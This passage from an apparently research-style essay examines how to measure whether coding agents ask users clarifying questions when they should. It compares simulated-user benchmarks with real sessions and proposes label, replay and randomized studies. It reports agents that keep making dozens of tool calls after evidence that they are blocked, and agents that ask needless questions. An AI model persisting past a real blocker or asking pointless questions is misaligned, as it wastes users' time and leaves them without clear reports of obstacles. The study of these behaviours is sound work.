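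Fable 5.2 could score near 80% even if it missed roughly one gap in five each time it tried a task. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that had a 78% chance of finding each gap and never made a coding mistake would solve about 39% of tasks on a single attempt and about 77% within three.

HiL-Bench also can't show whether these models bother users unnecessarily. Every task is missing information, so there are no fully specified tasks on which to measure f. Low precision reveals badly aimed questions, but an agent that asks good questions when information is missing might still ask pointless ones when the task is fully specified. The test's standing instructions also tell every agent to use ask_human when it can't find something itself, so the scores show how well models ask when told to.

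The same limit applies to an experiment in which Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each that didn't, with a further reward for the share of gaps found. At those values, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-four chance of targeting a gap. Training improved recall, precision and the solve rate, and practice on database tasks also helped with software tasks. But the model practiced only on tasks with gaps, so it couldn't learn from complete tasks when not to ask. Cursor's experience with Composer suggests that this omission matters.

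*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents facing barriers that they couldn't remove. After an agent had the evidence that it was blocked, it made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps. Agents given a tool for handing the problem to a person persisted much less, although they found the evidence no sooner. Some agents apparently keep going partly because they lack an obvious way to stop. Encouraging agents to use the tool created a risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed.

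Methods for choosing questions face the same trade-off. According to *CONTRA*, methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently. This produces many unnecessary questions, because the versions can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

Agents can also fail to make use of a helpful answer. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated users about 341 software projects and write up the requirements. Asking generally improved the write-ups and the code that followed, but the models that asked most effectively didn't always write the best requirements. Expert users settled questions quickly, while conversations with vague users were long and yielded little. *SWE-Clar* (2026) separates getting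 useful answers from using them by scoring an agent's answers to questions about the requirements apart from the software it then builds.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

All of these results depend on a model playing the user. A cooperative simulated user who knows every answer makes questions look more useful than they would be with someone who is busy or unsure. But a simulated user who volunteers details the agent would otherwise have to ask for makes questions look less necessary.

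*SWE-INTERACT* tests agents on 75 coding tasks with a simulated user. The tasks come from existing benchmarks rather than recorded sessions, but the user copies the terse, exacting style of a common type of developer in SWE-chat. This user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals requirements a few at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description and 26.7% when it had to work with the user.

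A simpler simulated user, who just gave the requirements when asked, needed about half as many exchanges with most agents. Changing which model played the exacting user had a similar effect. As the agent, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.0 exchanges per task when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 12.9 when GPT-5.5 played both roles. Any pause rate from such a test would therefore depend partly on how the user was simulated.

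#### Tests built from recorded sessions

Recorded sessions can make a simulated user behave more like a particular person. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded sessions into tasks that new agents can attempt. Its simulator has a list of what the original user wanted and what prompted each message. It doesn't resend the original messages, because a complaint about a bad edit makes no sense if the new agent never made that edit. After every agent turn, the simulator either sends a message or, by default, stays silent.

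The test scores how much correction each agent needs, with one point for an explicit correction and 0.2 for a hint that something may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.38 points per run, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, averaged 2.17. The score is a useful measure of the burden on users, but it doesn't show how often the agents asked questions. Wu and colleagues also selected sessions with clear goals from a pool of 11,260, so the test includes few of the ambiguous requests where asking matters most.

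Four annotators compared simulated conversations with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, by the researchers' own measure, the simulator conveyed only about 72% to 74% of what the original users had asked for in most cases.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested the accuracy of simulated users more directly. They took 89 recorded sessions and had four kinds of simulator write the next message at each point where the user had replied. A model then rated from 0 to 100 how closely each message matched the real one in content and style. Their own simulator tracks what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request.

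| Simulated user | Similarity of one reply | Similarity of three replies in a row | Replays with a premature request | Replays with silence or approval where the real user stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the user's goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* design | 35.0 | 31.4 | 53.4% | 3.4% |
| *SWE-Together* design | 51.3 | 40.4 | 12.9% | 96.1% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* design | 53.2 | 44.9 | 33.1% | 5.6% |

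The best simulator scored little more than half the maximum, and its replies became less like the real ones over three turns. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the same person might have replied differently on another day. In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

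The errors in the last two columns would distort a test of whether agents ask for input. A simulated user who makes requests too early may give the agent information before it has decided whether to ask, and one who lets mistakes pass makes guessing look safer than it is.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators gave more details per message, were more polite and objected less than people did. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

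Zhou and colleagues caution that the gap may differ in coding, and their participants were acting out a role rather than solving their own problems. The bias probably runs in the same direction in coding, at least for simulated users who simply cooperate. Better instructions may not remove it. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend running most tests with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set to check whether the conclusions hold.

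### Why one rate fits very different agents

Even with a perfect simulated user, a laboratory's asking rate wouldn't match the rate in a product's logs. Let p be the share of turns that need a question. The overall share of turns with a question is then

p·r + (1 − p)·f

The first part is the necessary questions the agent asks, and the second is the unnecessary ones. Researchers in a laboratory set p and measure r and f separately, but a product's logs contain only the sum of the two parts.

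The result depends heavily on p, the share of turns that need a question. In the experiment on shortened issues, where about half the tasks were incomplete, Claude Sonnet 4 asked on about 32% of tasks under the mild instruction. If only 5% of real turns needed a question and the model behaved the same way, it would ask in 10.4% of turns, and nearly three-quarters of its questions would be unnecessary. Under the strongest instruction it would catch 82% of the gaps instead of 56% but ask in only 7.0% of turns, so an agent's question rate can fall by a third even as it gets better at asking.

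Working backward from an observed rate is harder, because many combinations of p, r and f give the same sum. Suppose an agent asks in 3% of turns and f is 1%:

| Share of turns needing a question (p) | Needed questions asked (r) | Per 10,000 turns: needed and asked | Needed but not asked | Asked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 100% | 200 | 0 | 98 |
| 5% | 41% | 205 | 295 | 95 |
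| 20% | 11% | 220 | 1,780 | 80 |

The agent in the first row asks whenever it should, while the agent in the last row usually guesses instead. Yet their logs would contain almost the same number of questions, and a similar proportion of those questions would be useful. The agents differ in the turns where they didn't ask, so reading only the questions an agent asked can't show whether it asks enough.

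The observed rate of asking limits how many of the needed questions an agent could have asked. If 20% of turns needed a question, an agent that asked in 3% of turns would have asked in at most 15% of the turns that needed one. But the rate alone doesn't show whether any of its questions were needed.

Corrections help narrow the range, though it remains wide. Tang and colleagues' results, combined with the pushback rate in SWE-chat, suggest that vague instructions cause between 0.6 and 5 corrections per 100 turns. Suppose each of these corrections marks a missed question and no other questions were missed. With the same 3% rate and f at 1%, p would then be about 2.6% and r about 77% at the low end of the correction range, and about 7.1% and 29% at the high end. Including wrong guesses that users never noticed would lower r, while excluding corrections that no question would have prevented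 would raise it.

#### What counts as a needed question

The value of p also depends on the agent. In one SWE-INTERACT task, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same brief request and could explore the same code. Scored against a list of the task's requirements, GPT-5.5's plan earned 96 of 100 points and Gemini's earned 19. One agent may be able to work out a detail that another has to ask about. A new model might therefore ask less often because it can work out more on its own, even if its judgment about when to ask is the same as an older model's.

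Laboratory tests and real use also differ in when an agent needs to ask. HiL-Bench is designed so that an agent can hardly ever pass without the missing facts, and its simulated human doesn't come back later to correct a wrong guess. In an ordinary coding session, wrong guesses are often easy to fix, so continuing without asking could be reasonable even where it could fail the test.

Finally, laboratory tests may measure the rate of asking per task, while product logs measure it per turn. If an agent asks one question in 30% of laboratory tasks, and comparable real work takes three turns per task, the equivalent rate in a log would be 10% of turns. Researchers would need to make this conversion before using r and f from a laboratory test to predict a product's question rate.

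### Studies that could connect the two

#### Expert labels on real turns

The most direct approach would be to have experienced programmers judge whether the agent should have asked a question in each of a random sample of real turns. They would see the conversation and the code as they stood when the agent had to choose, but not what happened next, since knowing that a guess failed makes a question look more necessary. The sample would need to include both turns where the agent asked and turns where it didn't.

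Suppose the agent asks a question in 30 of every 1,000 turns, and the experts judge 20 of those questions necessary. They also find that 3% of the other 970 turns, or about 29, needed a question. The agent therefore asked in 20 of the 49 turns that needed a question, so r is about 41%. It also asked in 10 of the 951 turns that didn't need one, so f is about 1%.

Researchers could run such a study on SWE-chat's public transcripts without a company's cooperation, but the labels would have to be very accurate. If the experts labeled 1,000 silent turns and marked 30 as needing a question, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%, and r from about 50% down to 32%. Labeling mistakes could change r even more. If only 1% of silent turns needed a question and the experts wrongly flagged another 2%, r would be about 67%, not the 41% their labels would imply.

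The experts could also disagree with each other. Tang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about what caused a breakdown, even when they could see the whole session. Experts who haven't seen the outcome would have less information, and they may know less about the project than the developer did. The developers could label some of the turns themselves, which would show how often outside experts misjudge what the user would have wanted.

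#### Replays with a question inserted

Another approach is to take a recorded turn where the agent guessed and run it twice, once with the agent asking first and once with it going ahead. Comparing the finished work and the number of later corrections would show whether the question was worth asking. Repeating this on a random sample of turns, including ones that went well, would show how often a question only wastes time.

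Kim and colleagues replayed each of their 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored each replay on how much of the user's work the agent completed, with a penalty for needing more messages than the original session. With their own user simulator, the agent told to avoid those actions scored higher on 52 tasks, lower on 23 and the same on the rest. With the other three kinds of simulator, the difference was small enough to be chance.

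This shows that a replay can detect better behavior if the simulated user is good enough. But the agent already knew what the user would dislike, which a question might not have revealed. To test asking, the researchers could instead tell one version of the agent to ask the user a particular question at the decisive moment. Their scoring would already count the user's answer against that version, because it includes every message after the opening request.

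The simulated user's answers would be the main weakness. Kim and colleagues' simulator relies on what the real user said during the session, so it may have no basis for answering questions about anything else. It could also give an answer that the real user worked out only after seeing the agent's first attempt, which would exaggerate the benefit of asking early.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used a similar branching design in customer service. It restarted recorded conversations from 34 points each in retail and airlines, and compared two ways for an agent to question itself before replying. In retail, one method needed 4.47 fewer follow-up messages from the simulated customer than the other, but the airline results showed no clear difference. The agent's questions all went to a searchable store of information, not the customer, so the study shows how the design can be used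 but doesn't measure the value of asking people.

#### Randomized settings in deployment

A company could also run an experiment on its own users, randomly giving some a version that asks when unsure and others a version that makes a reasonable assumption, with the same model and permission settings. If the version that asks more leads to fewer corrections and more finished work for the same amount of user time, the original was asking too little. The company wouldn't need to know p or decide which turns needed a question.

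Such a trial would need a lot of data. Suppose the first version raises the question rate from 3% to 6% of turns, and one in three of the extra questions prevents a correction. If users push back after 46% of turns, as in SWE-chat, that share would fall only to 45%. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 39,000 turns in each group, and more in practice because turns from the same user resemble each other. A large developer could collect that many turns quickly, but most academic groups couldn't.

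Companies already run trials of this type. Cursor, for example, has compared Composer versions in live use, and the outcomes it measured would also suit a trial of how asking questions affects results. But the versions differed in their overall training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of asking.

A more precise trial would randomize individual questions. When the agent was about to ask one, the product would either let it ask or, at random, withhold the question and tell the agent to use its best guess. This trial would need far fewer turns to measure how much the agent's existing questions help, because every turn compared would involve a question. To learn about missed questions, the company could also prompt the agent to ask in a small random share of the turns where it would not have asked. The trial would have to exclude requests for approval before risky actions, where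 a wrong guess could do lasting damage.
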